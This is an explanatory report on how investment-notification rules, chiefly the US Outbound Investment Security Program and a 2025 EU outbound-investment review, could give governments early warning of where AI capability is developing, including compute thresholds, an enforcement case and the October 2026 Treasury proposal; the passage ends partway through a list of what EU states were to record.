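# Mandatory Deal Notification as Early Warning of Where AI Capability Is Forming

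## What is a deal-notification rule, and what would count as early warning?

A deal-notification rule is a law that requires a firm to tell a government agency about a deal, such as an investment, a merger or an export. The firm's report, or *notice*, does not make the deal unlawful. The United States has had such a rule for large mergers since the 1970s, so that antitrust officials can review them before they close. More recently, governments have begun to write similar rules for national security. Since January 2, 2025, the Outbound Investment Security Program (OISP) has required Americans who invest in certain Chinese companies working on chips or artificial intelligence to report the investment to the US Treasury. "Outbound" means that the money is invested in a company abroad.

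Officials hope to learn more from the security notices than the facts of each deal. The means to build and run advanced AI keep spreading to new firms and countries (*AI capability diffusion*), and governments have trouble seeing much of that spread. If every American investor in a young Chinese AI company had to file a notice, the notices might show which companies were on the rise before their models made the news. How well this would work depends largely on the kind of rule that requires the notices.

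### Ban, approval or report

A state that worries about some kind of deal can ban it, require approval first, or require only a report. The law bans shops from selling whisky to children. A town requires a family to get approval before adding a floor to its house, and the planning office may refuse. In many places, a person who sells a car has to tell the vehicle registry who bought it, and the registry records the sale but can't block it.

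The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) lists bills in which members of Congress proposed three ways to regulate American investment in China. One bill required notices, one prohibited investment in key sectors, and one set up case-by-case review. People nicknamed the third approach "reverse CFIUS" after the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the group of agencies that reviews foreign investment in US companies for security risks.

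The system that took effect bans some investments and requires investors to report others, but no official reviews or approves a deal beforehand. Biden (2023), in *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, told the Treasury to ban investments in technologies that pose a "particularly acute" threat, and to require notices for technologies that only "may contribute" to one. A *prohibited deal* is one the law forbids, and a *notifiable deal* is one the law allows as long as the investor reports it. Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound* explains that the investor has to investigate the target company and work out whether the deal is prohibited, notifiable or free of any duty. Congress kept this design in December 2025, when it passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which wrote the OISP into statute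 and ordered new rules.

### Before closing and after

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a merger law from the 1970s, requires more than a report but less than an approval. Companies that plan a large merger must send a form (an *HSR filing*) to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. The FTC explains that they may not close the deal until a waiting period has run out or the government has cut it short. The wait is usually 30 days, according to the FTC (2024). If officials demand more documents, they get another 30 days once the companies have handed over most of them. Officials cannot block the merger themselves. The FTC says an agency that thinks the merger is illegal has to ask a federal judge to stop it, so the deal can go ahead if the government does nothing.

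An OISP notice is due within 30 days after a deal is completed, so Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes it as a post-closing requirement. Some investors wanted 90 or 180 days. The Treasury Department rejected those longer periods in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the rule that set up the program, because investors gather most of the information well before closing. By that reasoning, they could also file before closing. The Treasury accepts early notices but does not require them.

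If the same deal needed both forms, the HSR filing could reach the government about 60 days sooner, 30 days before closing instead of 30 days after. The extra time matters a lot to an agency that wants to stop a deal, but less to one that only wants to know who is building what, because a company spends its new money over months or years.

### What changes hands

An AI developer needs money, chips, skilled people, data and, often, somebody else's trained model to start from. Laws about deals cover some of these but miss others almost completely.

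Money is the easiest input to cover with a notification rule, because a share purchase has a date, a price and two parties, and so is easy to define in law. The OISP covers purchases of shares, some loans that can turn into shares, joint ventures, new operations abroad and some stakes in foreign funds. Chips are nearly as easy to track when they are shipped across a border, because the exporter of an advanced AI chip often needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that oversees sensitive exports. They are much harder to follow when a developer rents them by the hour in a data center in a third country. An engineer who moves from one laboratory to another has also made a deal, but investment law doesn't cover ordinary job contracts. Data from the open web often has no seller, and a developer that downloads a free model has made no investment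 to report.

Money is still a better clue than that list suggests, because other help usually comes with it. Both Biden and the Treasury Department justified the program partly on the grounds that American capital brings managerial help, access to networks of talent and investors, a better reputation and easier fundraising later. An investor's notice about a share purchase is therefore evidence about people too, but weak evidence, because the same investor can bring a great deal of help or none, and the price will not show which.

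A takeover transfers much more. In January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo, a Chinese-controlled company, to sell a chip business it had bought from the American firm EMCORE. Mondaq's *White House Orders Divestiture of Digital Chip Business Following CFIUS Investigation* lists what HieFo had to give up, including contracts, inventory, parts and intellectual property. Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026) gives the price as $2.92 million plus liabilities of unclear value. That is tiny for the chip industry, so a deal's size is a poor guide to how much know-how it transfers.

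### The case for asking

The simplest argument for requiring notice of deals instead of banning them is that mistakes in the rule do less harm. Officials writing a ban have to judge the technology correctly at the time. If they ban too much, American investors lose business and may not even slow the Chinese company down. The Congressional Research Service reports that some US business groups fear foreign firms will take whatever market share the Americans give up. If officials require too many notices, investors file unnecessary forms, which is a real burden but a much smaller one.

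Notices can also show officials more of a market that they otherwise see only in part, because private companies do not have to announce who funds them and many don't. The Treasury Department said the forms were meant to make American deals in these technologies more visible to the government, reveal trends in a sector and the capital flows behind them, and inform later policy. Investors asked for less paperwork, but Treasury refused to exempt later funding rounds in a company that an investor had already reported, because officials wanted to see the volume of investment as well as the names. It also kept questions about co-investors and ultimate owners, although some investors said their contracts forbade them to answer. With those answers, officials can in principle map who funds whom across deals.

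The last argument is that a government that does not yet understand a technology can ask for notices first and decide about bans later. Biden provided for this by telling the Treasury to consider within a year whether the rules needed changing, and to report to the president at least annually on trends in the notifiable deals. The COINS Act, in the text hosted by the legal research site Counsel Stack, also lets congressional committee leaders ask the Treasury whether a technology belongs on the prohibited or the notifiable list.

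In its proposal for the new rules, published on October 22, 2026, the Treasury went straight to a broad ban on biotechnology deals. Rhodium Group wrote in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) that it had expected the Treasury to make these deals notifiable first, so that officials could learn where the risks lay.

The Treasury proposed the same for AI. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the OISP currently bans investment in developers of AI systems for certain uses or above certain levels of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and requires notices for some lesser systems. The proposal would ban investment in a covered company that develops any "SI system" ("super intelligence", the Treasury's new term for an AI system). Rhodium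 Group explains the change as a concession that AI is moving too fast for any single compute figure to identify the advanced models. That is a problem for notices as much as for bans, because a rule that bans some deals and requires notice of others needs a line between them.

If the Treasury adopts the proposal, the notices for AI systems will stop, because the duty to notify under the COINS Act, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, does not apply to a deal that the Treasury has prohibited. It is therefore odd that Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, welcomed the proposal as a signal that Washington "is tracking where U.S. capital is flowing" (quoted in Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). For AI systems, it would mostly track capital that violates the law or gets around it.

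### The case against

A notice contains little beyond the answers to the questions on the form. The OISP form covers the investor, the target, the commercial reason for the deal and the target's relevant activities at that time. Suppose an American fund buys shares in a company that makes advertising software, and a year later the company starts training large models. One commenter asked the Treasury Department to require a new notice in such cases, but the Treasury declined because investors would have had to keep reporting on companies long after the deal. An investor must file a late notice only if it learns of something that would have made the deal reportable at the time, such as a plan the target already had. This seems a fair way to limit the reporting burden, but it misses companies that turn to AI after the investment, which early warning is supposed to catch.

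Definitions also leave gaps. Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, took money from the American venture firm Benchmark and moved its legal home to Singapore. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury then struggled to justify its review of the investment, and the new proposal would look at where a company does its main business, regardless of the address it gives. The program also excludes purchases of listed shares.

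A *non-notified deal* is one for which an agency has received no notice, even though notice was required or the agency wants to examine the deal. HieFo told CFIUS about its purchase only after the committee's team for such deals had started to investigate, Debevoise notes. The case ended in a presidential order. Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, so the timing doesn't prove that HieFo broke a filing rule. Congress evidently expects some outbound deals to go unreported too. The COINS Act requires the Treasury to set up a process for finding them, though only where the information is "reasonably available", according to Counsel Stack's text of the act.

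Critics raise the objection about non-filers against every disclosure law, but it is stronger than usual here because an investor with something to hide has the most reason to call a deal exempt. A 30-day delay seems minor by comparison.

### Four tests

The arguments on both sides are about quantities, so measures are useful. Each measure needs a list of *developers that matter*, meaning the AI developers whose work turned out to be important. Somebody has to draw up that list with hindsight, and people will disagree about borderline cases.

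- **Coverage** is the share of the developers that matter about whom an agency received at least one notice.
- **Precision** is the share of notices that concern a developer that matters.
- **Lead time** is the time between the agency receiving a notice and the developer's capability becoming publicly visible.
- **Use** is whether officials did anything with the notices, such as open an inquiry or change a rule.

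Suppose a country has 20 important AI developers. Twelve of them take money that the rule covers, and the other eight rely on their own profits or state funds. Investors report six of the twelve deals. The agency receives 100 notices, 94 of them about companies that never become important in AI. Coverage is 6 of 20 developers, or 30 percent, and precision is 6 of 100 notices, or 6 percent.

Coverage is 30 percent because the rule applies to 12 of the 20 developers, and investors file for six of those. Even full compliance would raise coverage only to 60 percent, because investors have no duty to report the other eight.

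The agency could try either of two reforms. The first is to enforce the existing rule until everybody files. If investors had been ignoring the rule for half of the important deals and half of the rest, the agency would then get 200 notices, 12 of them useful. The second is to widen the rule to more kinds of funding. If this covered four more developers, investors might file for two of them. The wider rule would also cover many ordinary deals, raising the total to 400 notices.

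| Invented case | Developers reported | Notices | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 6 of 20 | 100 | 30% | 6% |
| Same rule, everybody files | 12 of 20 | 200 | 60% | 6% |
| Wider rule, half file | 8 of 20 | 400 | 40% | 2% |

Widening the rule raised coverage by ten points but cut precision to a third of what it was. Officials used to read about 17 notices for each useful one and now read 50, which may make the useful ones harder to find. Precision falls whenever the added notices are less likely to be useful than the existing ones, and here only 2 of the 300 extra notices were useful. Narrowing a rule can raise precision. Wiseman and Tang report that the Treasury's proposal would exempt investments of $50,000 or less. That probably reduces coverage only slightly, since few serious AI developers depend on investments that small, and it gives officials fewer notices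 to read.

Low precision does not by itself make a rule useless. The Treasury Department's *Privacy Act Exemptions* (2024) defends keeping a broad range of information because officials cannot always tell at the time of collection what will turn out to be relevant. The same document limits what outsiders can learn by letting the Treasury withhold classified and investigative records in the notice database from the people they concern, in case those people take steps to avoid scrutiny. So researchers outside government can rarely measure precision, but they can approximate coverage by taking developers who are already famous and working out which of their deals a given rule would have caught.

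Lead time can be negative. If a funding round closes on March 1, the investor files on March 31 and the developer releases a striking model on December 1, the agency has had eight months' warning. But a striking model also attracts investors. If the round closes two weeks after the release and the investor again takes 30 days to file, the notice arrives about six weeks after the model became public. A rule could score well on coverage even if many of its notices arrived that late.

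### The main US regimes

The rules differ most in who must file and when. HSR filings depend largely on size. Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026* puts the 2026 threshold at $133.9 million, with a further test for the size of the companies. CFIUS filings depend on the buyer and the technology. They are mostly voluntary, but ArentFox Schiff's *CFIUS Strikes Again* notes that some critical-technology deals require one. For the OISP, the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) lists venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individual investors among those who have filed so far. Comments on the proposed regulations close on December 7, 2026, and the Treasury has until March 13, 2027 to issue the final rule.

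| Regime | Who files | When | With whom | About what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OISP, now | US investors | Within 30 days after closing | Treasury | Investments in Chinese firms that work on some chips and some AI systems; others are banned |
| OISP, as proposed | US investors, and US executives who knowingly direct such a deal for a foreign company | Within 30 days after closing | Treasury | Some chips, chip-making equipment and data-center links; AI systems move to the banned list |
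| HSR filing | Both merging parties | Before closing, then a wait of usually 30 days | FTC and Justice Department | Mergers and share purchases above the size thresholds |
| CFIUS | The foreign buyer and the US company | Normally before closing; sometimes only after CFIUS asks | CFIUS, which the Treasury chairs | Foreign investment in US companies; mandatory for some critical technologies |
| BIS export license | The exporter | Before shipping, and the exporter needs approval | BIS | Sensitive goods, software and technology, including advanced AI chips |

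## What has the US outbound investment program collected?

In July 2023 the US Senate voted 91 to 6 for an amendment to the annual defense bill that would have required Americans to notify the Treasury of certain investments in AI, advanced chips, quantum technology and a few other fields in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The amendment, offered by John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, would not have banned any investments. Notice of most deals would have been due 14 days before closing, about six weeks earlier than today's deadline.

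The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists the proposal as the Outbound Investment Transparency Act. House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final defense bill that December. Its main opponent, Patrick McHenry, the Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, preferred sanctions on named Chinese companies, an existing tool that makes clear which companies investors must avoid. Sanctions are a simpler way to keep money from a company that officials already worry about, but they don't help officials find companies they have never heard of, because a company has to be named before it can be sanctioned.

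### From an order to a statute

The executive branch already had its own program under way when the amendment died. On August 9, 2023, 15 days after the Senate vote, President Biden signed an executive order that called for notice of some deals and bans on others. The Treasury asked for comments that day and received 60 letters, then more than 40 on the draft rule it issued in June 2024. According to the Treasury, commenters wanted clear definitions, a rule no more burdensome than necessary, and consistency with other federal programs. The Treasury published the final rule on November 15, 2024, 15 months after the order.

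The order rested on the president's emergency powers, so any later president could have withdrawn it. In 2025 the Trump administration reviewed whether the program's controls were strong enough (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On December 18, 2025, Congress gave the program a firmer legal basis by passing the COINS Act as part of another defense bill. The act's provisions last seven years.

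The COINS Act changed little at first. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains that the Treasury has 450 days to write new regulations and the 2024 rule stays in force in the meantime. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) lists the countries the act adds alongside China: Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and, for as long as Nicolás Maduro's government lasted, Venezuela. Few advanced AI developers work in these countries, except possibly Russia, so the longer list should add little coverage.

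The COINS Act requires the Treasury to write one list of technologies for notices and another for bans. *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), a Newsroom America report on the Treasury's announcement, lists the act's five fields: chips, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems. The Treasury sets the technical parameters for both lists. It can add other fields after consulting congressional committees and taking public comment, and it has used that power to propose adding biotechnology.

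Congress therefore kept the notice tier but let the Treasury decide how much AI it covers. The Treasury's 2024 rule included a good deal of AI in that tier, while its October 2026 proposal would include none.

### Who has to file

The duty to file falls on a "US person", meaning a US citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, a company organized under US law and its foreign branches, or anyone in the United States. A Chinese citizen investing from an office in California is therefore a US person, as is an American running a fund in Singapore.

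The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* requires a US person to report each notifiable deal made by that person "or its controlled foreign entity". Control generally means holding more than half of the votes or of the board's voting power, and a fund's manager also counts as controlling the fund. Without the clause on foreign entities, an American firm could avoid the rule by investing through a fund it set up in Shanghai.

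The investor has to have known, or been in a position to know, what the Chinese company does. The Treasury counts actual knowledge, awareness that something is highly probable, and anything the investor could have learned through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". In practice, this means asking the company questions and getting promises in the contract. An investor who never asked how much computing power a company used can't rely on that ignorance later. The standard is sensible, but it makes a notice only as accurate as what a start-up tells investors while it is raising money from them.

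The target company must be Chinese and do one of the listed activities. Under the 2024 rule, a company counts as Chinese if it has its legal home, headquarters or main business in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, or if Chinese persons own half of it or more. That includes a Cayman Islands holding company with Chinese majority owners. The rule also covers some companies that only hold a stake in a Chinese AI or chip business, if that business accounts for more than half of their revenue, profit or spending.

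### Where the line runs for AI

Many AI companies in China do nothing that triggers the 2024 rule. A company that makes a small customer-service chatbot, for example, can usually take American investment without a notice. The rule sorts AI developers by the purpose of their systems and the computing power used to train them. The October 2026 proposal would replace all of these distinctions with a ban.

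| What the Chinese company develops | Rule since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI only for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or that the company intends for such use | Banned | Banned |
| AI with a design suited to those uses among others | Notice | Banned |
| AI that the company intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notice | Banned |
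| AI with training compute above 10^25 operations (above 10^24 if the data is mainly biological sequences) | Banned | Banned |
| Other AI with training compute above 10^23 operations | Notice | Banned |
| Any other AI system | No duty | Banned |

The tests for military and surveillance use depend on fine distinctions, such as what a company intends its product for. Suppose a company sells image-recognition software that can both sort parcels and find tanks in satellite photographs. The law bans the investment if the company intends the software for the army. If the company designed it for both uses but intends to sell it only to parcel firms, the investor can go ahead and file a notice. Investors therefore have a strong incentive to believe that the intended use is civilian.

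The compute lines are more objective. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, about five years before the rule began, took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations to train, which is already above the notice line. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers used in 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, a thousand H100s would pass 10^23 operations in about three days and 10^25 in about nine and a half months, while ten thousand would pass 10^25 in about a month.

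The notice tier covers training runs from a few days' work on a modest cluster up to a hundred times that size. This is a good design for early warning, since almost anyone in China who trains a large language model from scratch has to pass through the tier before reaching its upper limit. The design is weaker above that limit, because once a company crosses 10^25, Americans can't buy more shares in it and there is nothing further to notify.

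### What a filing looks like

Suppose an American venture fund pays $8 million for 5 percent of a Shenzhen company that has no military customers and has trained a language model with 2 × 10^24 operations. The deal is notifiable because the compute is above the threshold for notification and below the threshold for a ban. If it closes on March 3, the fund has until April 2 to file through the Treasury's online portal.

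Section 850.405 of the regulations sets out what goes in the form. The fund would describe:

- itself and the Chinese company, with a contact person who can answer questions;
- its commercial reason for investing and why it thinks the rule covers the deal;
- the date of completion, the price and how it worked out the price;
- the shares, votes and board seats it holds afterward;
- the company's relevant activity, with any end uses and customers the fund knows of.

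An investor in a chip company also reports which generation of manufacturing technology the company uses.

The most useful entries for an official tracking who is building what are probably the board seats and the description of the company's work. An investor with a board seat will keep learning about the company, and officials can question that investor later. The fund doesn't have to list the company's chips or senior engineers, which would be better evidence of what the company can do next.

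Now suppose that the Shenzhen company trains its next model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Its American investor may not join the next funding round, and has no duty to report that the company has grown. The Treasury would have a notice from when the company was small but none from when it became important. Officials who remember the company could look it up elsewhere, but they would get no new notice about it.

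An investor who discovers after a deal that it required notice has 30 days to file. The 30 days start only when the investor actually knows, so one who stops asking questions after the deal may never have to file.

### The exceptions

Much American money can reach Chinese technology companies without a notice to the Treasury. The rule exempts publicly traded securities, so an American pension fund can hold shares in a listed Chinese AI company without reporting it. Fund investors who supply money but don't choose the investments are exempt if they commit no more than $2 million or if the fund promises by contract not to put their money into covered deals. The rule also exempts certain loans by groups of banks, transfers within a corporate group, some deals under older binding commitments, and purchases that completely buy out a Chinese owner.

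The Treasury made exceptions for passive investments because it wanted to catch those that bring help as well as capital, and a shareholder who buys through a stock exchange brings almost no help. An investor in listed shares loses the exception if it gets rights, such as a say in management, that go beyond the standard protections for small shareholders.

The exception for listed shares matters less for early warning than the sums involved suggest, because a company normally has to publish a prospectus before it lists. The exception for passive fund investors is a bigger problem. A large American endowment can put $50 million into a Chinese venture fund that promises to keep the endowment's money out of covered companies. The fund can then invest other investors' money in those companies, and the endowment files nothing, so the Treasury gets no record of them from its investment.

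Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) finds that the COINS Act largely keeps the existing exceptions, and the proposed floor of $50,000 would mainly benefit individuals and start-up accelerators.

### About five notices a month

The program has collected about 100 notices in about 21 months, according to the Treasury Department's October 2026 proposal. That is a little under five a month for chips and AI together. In the same period, the Treasury published answers to more than 50 frequently asked questions.

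Each American investor must file separately for each funding round, so those notices cover fewer than 100 Chinese companies if any company had two American investors or raised money twice. If the companies average two notices each, the notices cover about 50 companies, and only some of those work on AI.

Whether that is a lot depends on how many deals there were to report. Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University found in *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023) that American investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies from 2015 through 2021, which is also slightly under five a month. Their figure covers AI companies of every kind and counts each deal once, however many Americans joined it, while the Treasury's includes chip companies and leaves out many small AI firms. Their figure also comes from a boom, and American venture investment in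 China has fallen steeply since. So a hundred notices is not absurdly low, and it is hard to argue from the number alone that most investors are ignoring the rule.

It would be just as hard to argue that American investors comply. They may have mostly left Chinese AI, shaped their deals to fit the exceptions, or failed to file. The Treasury evidently suspects that some are not complying. It said in the proposal that it had been closely watching unreported or potentially prohibited investments, and it published its first case in October 2026.

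### The Amidi case

On April 19, 2025, about three and a half months after the OISP began, a Chinese investment fund put approximately $92,478 into Noematrix (Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology), a private company that works on robotics and "embodied" AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The fund was a subsidiary of Amidi, LLC, which is also the parent of the start-up accelerator Plug and Play Tech Center. Amidi did not file the required notice, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), Newsroom America's account of the Treasury's announcement.

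The buyer and the target were both Chinese, and the sum was tiny. Amidi owed a notice only because it controlled the buyer. The rule probably covered Noematrix because robot control is one of the uses that make an AI deal notifiable. The deal would have been legal if Amidi had filed a notice.

The notice was due by May 19, 2025. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) confirms that the Treasury fined Amidi in July 2026. The Treasury announced the fine on October 7. If Amidi had filed on the due date, officials would have known about the stake at least 13 months before they imposed the penalty and more than 16 months before they announced it. The Treasury hasn't said when it found the deal, so officials could have learned of it up to about 14 months late.

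| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2, 2025 | The OISP takes effect |
| April 19, 2025 | Amidi's Chinese fund invests in Noematrix |
| May 19, 2025 | Last day to file the notice |
| July 2026 | The Treasury fines Amidi $200,000 |
| October 7, 2026 | The Treasury announces the fine |

The Treasury said it found the deal through regular compliance work and market monitoring, but it hasn't named the data it used. China's company registry publishes the shareholders of many private firms, and commercial databases collect funding announcements, so a patient analyst could have found a stake like this without secret sources. This is encouraging for enforcement, because investors can't count on small deals going unnoticed. It also slightly weakens the case for notices. A notice would have saved the Treasury time and given it details such as the reason for investing, but officials could have learned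 of the $92,478 stake without one.

One case can't show how often monitoring works. The Treasury can only penalize deals it finds, and Amidi's is the first it has penalized. Monitoring is least likely to catch deals with no public trace, so a notice would help most with those.

Amidi's fine was more than twice the size of the investment. Under the emergency-powers law behind the program, the maximum civil penalty is the larger of twice the deal's value or a fixed sum that the Treasury adjusts for inflation. U.S. Treasury's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* put the fixed sum at $377,700 in 2025. Twice the deal's value was only about $185,000, so the fixed sum set the limit, and Amidi paid a little over half of it. A penalty tied only to deal size would do little to deter an accelerator that makes many small investments.

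U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* also stresses the importance of prompt and complete self-disclosure of violations. Every investor who self-discloses gives the Treasury what amounts to a late notice.

A notice about Noematrix would have been useful as early warning only if the company becomes important, and it is too soon to tell whether it will. An accelerator makes small investments in many young companies, so its notices would include many firms that never become important and perhaps one or two that do.

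### The October 2026 proposal

The Treasury's proposal would replace notices for companies like Noematrix with a flat ban on AI deals. Rhodium Group reads the term "SI system" as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. Amidi's stake was above the $50,000 floor. Under the proposal, if the Treasury kept its current approach to subsidiaries, Amidi would have had to take all reasonable steps to stop its Chinese fund from investing, and the Treasury would not have expected a notice.

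Some deals in chips and computing hardware would stay notifiable. Rhodium Group lists high-performance interconnects, the links that let thousands of processors in a data center work on one job. Investors would also have to report deals with companies that develop or produce any chip not on the banned list, including firms that only test or assemble chips. The same would apply to deals with makers of testing, packaging and older-generation manufacturing equipment.

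The hardware ban would also expand to cover high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor), inputs for deep-ultraviolet lithography (which prints chip patterns with light), radiation-hardened chips, and several optical parts for AI data centers. A notifiable deal would be banned if the target, or any of its affiliates or subsidiaries, appears on certain government lists, such as the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it links to the Chinese military.

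Those lists would remove mostly familiar names from the notices. If the Pentagon has already listed a chipmaker, officials are unlikely to learn of its existence from a notice. The AI ban would also remove notices about unknown companies, which are the most valuable ones.

The proposal would also add some notices, because an American executive at a European or Japanese company would have to report any notifiable deal that he or she knowingly directs there. Until now, such executives have only had to avoid directing banned deals. The change might give the Treasury a better view of chip deals by non-American firms, or it might persuade those firms to keep Americans out of the decisions. Many firms will probably keep them out, since doing so is easy.

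The Treasury's total of 100 notices doesn't separate chips from AI, so the effect on the total flow of notices is hard to predict. If half of the notices so far concerned AI, the ban would cut the flow from about five a month to two or three, not counting any added by the wider hardware categories. Notices about AI developers would fall to zero whatever the split.

Hardware notices could make up for a little of this. The form covers the customers an investor knows of, so a fund that buys into an interconnect maker might name the AI company buying the interconnects. But a supplier may have dozens of customers, and an investor with 3 percent of the shares may know only the largest.

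Under a ban, officials could still learn about AI deals in other ways. Investors who have broken the rule may report their own violations, and anyone can send a tip to an address the Treasury has set up. The COINS Act also requires a procedure for advisory opinions, through which investors could ask how the rules apply. Such a request might describe a deal before it happens, earlier than any notice would. But Skadden expects the procedure to be narrow and limited, and lawyers would have fewer questions about a flat ban on AI than about a compute threshold.

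### Reasons and objections

The Treasury presents the proposal as a way to carry out Congress's request to keep American money from helping adversaries modernize their armies, run surveillance states and abuse human rights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would strengthen the existing program. On AI, Rhodium Group explains persuasively that no single benchmark can keep up with the technology. A threshold of 10^25 operations was meant to identify the most advanced models, but a company with ten thousand ordinary training chips can cross it in a month. Better training methods also let developers get more out of the same compute, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold get stronger every year.

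A flat ban is also simpler to apply. Investors and officials need to know only whether a company is Chinese and whether it develops AI, whereas under the tiered rule they must judge a start-up's intentions, which can change. Craig Singleton, the think-tank analyst who welcomed the proposal as a sign that Washington is tracking capital, also told Wiseman and Tang that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can". Anyone who believes that would accept losing some notices in order to stop the investment.

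The objections so far are mostly about breadth. WilmerHale calls the AI ban significantly more restrictive than the current system and expects more compliance work for investors, funds and banks with business in China. Rhodium Group describes a worry that American companies will lose out to European and other foreign firms that can still invest, and expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar controls. If those partners require notification of some deals that Americans can no longer make, the United States could end up relying on its allies for information it used to collect itself.

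The Treasury could also have dropped the compute thresholds but kept the notices as early warning. It could have kept the ban for military and surveillance systems and asked for a notice about every other AI investment above some dollar amount. Critics would object that nearly every Chinese technology company now develops something that runs on a model, so the Treasury would receive notices about investments in food-delivery apps. That concern is fair, but the program receives about five notices a month, and officials could read several times that number. The concern seems a better reason to set a high dollar threshold than to give up the notices.

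The more American investors are still active in Chinese AI, the more money a ban would stop and the more information would be lost because notices were no longer filed. If nearly all of them have left, both effects would be very small.

As of early December 2026, the rule is still a proposal and open for comment. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal was only the first step in a fairly long process. According to the Treasury Department, deals completed before the new rule applies will stay under the old one, so investors must keep reporting AI deals for now. The Treasury could also keep finding unreported deals from 2025 and 2026 after the duty to report new deals ends.

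## What have other governments learned from watching outbound investment?

On January 15, 2025, thirteen days after the American program took effect, the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, asked the 27 member states to find out what European investors had been buying and building abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. The Commission didn't ban any deals or require investors to report them. It wanted information because a group of Commission and national experts had confirmed that member states did not systematically collect data on individual outbound deals or review them in a way that would reveal security risks.

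That admission, in the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63* (2025), is still the clearest public result of the exercise. The rest of the document is a plan to fill the gap.

The Commission had moved slowly, setting up the expert group in July 2023 and publishing a white paper in January 2024. Denmark's business ministry replied that the EU needed "more sufficient data" before it developed tools such as outbound screening. The Dutch government told its parliament that the white paper's monitoring plan was a way to collect missing data. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, saw a gap in the EU's defenses because a company can pass on skills and techniques through an investment without exporting anything. It hoped the monitoring would show how big the problem was, "if a problem at all".

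### A high bar for AI, none for chips

The Commission named ten critical technology areas in 2023 but cut them to three for this review, partly to limit the work for governments and companies. Within AI it narrowed the scope much further, to generative systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and smaller generative systems that developers trained largely on biological or genomic data or designed for biotechnology, space or defense.

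The American notice tier for general AI runs from 10^23 to 10^25 operations, and the European review starts at the top of that range. The review would not cover the imaginary Shenzhen company when its model used 2 × 10^24 operations, only when its next model used 3 × 10^25. By then a developer has usually spent a great deal of money and attracted attention. The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25 as the threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which may be why the Commission picked it. The threshold is reasonable for regulating finished models but poor for finding companies while they are still growing.

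The Commission set no technical threshold for chips. The review covers chip design and design software, fabrication, packaging, testing, manufacturing equipment and its core components, and materials, including specialty chemicals, rare gases and wafers. This broad scope suits Europe, which is strong in equipment (the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines). A government that followed the text closely would probably receive reports of many more chip deals than AI deals, and would learn about AI mainly through the AI industry's suppliers.

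### Which deals, where and since when

The European list of deals is longer than the American one. It includes mergers, new subsidiaries, joint ventures, some venture capital and acquisitions that give the buyer a say in management. It also includes contracts that transfer the assets or know-how a business needs to operate. A European company that sold a foreign partner the designs and methods for a production line could fall within the review even if it bought no shares.

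Like the Treasury, the Commission left out passive money, including ordinary bank lending and any non-controlling investment made only for the return. Venture capital counts if it brings help such as managerial advice or contacts, and if the investor has expertise in one of the three technologies or has invested in them before. A shipping family's fund could therefore probably buy its first stake in an AI laboratory without entering the review. To cover indirect routes, the Commission included investments made through vehicles outside the EU, existing subsidiaries and joint ventures.

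The review applies to every country outside the EU, although states may concentrate on riskier destinations. In principle, a French fund's stake in a Californian AI developer counts as much as a stake in a Beijing one. This breadth is a clear advantage over the American program, which covers only China, for learning where AI capability is forming worldwide. It would make the review less precise for learning about China alone, because officials would have to separate the Chinese deals from the American and British ones.

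States were to look at new and ongoing deals and at all those completed since January 1, 2021, or earlier if a deal caused particular concern. A deal from the start of that period would have been almost five and a half years old when the final reports were due, which is far too late for a warning. But old deals give officials a baseline, and they could check which investors had backed companies that later became important. The Treasury can't do this with its notices until it has collected them for several more years.

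### What states were to record

For each deal, the Commission asked for:

- the parties, where they were incorporated, and their ultimate owners as far as the state knew;
- the type and rough value of the investment, with any shares, votes and decision-making rights;
- the products, services and technologies involved;
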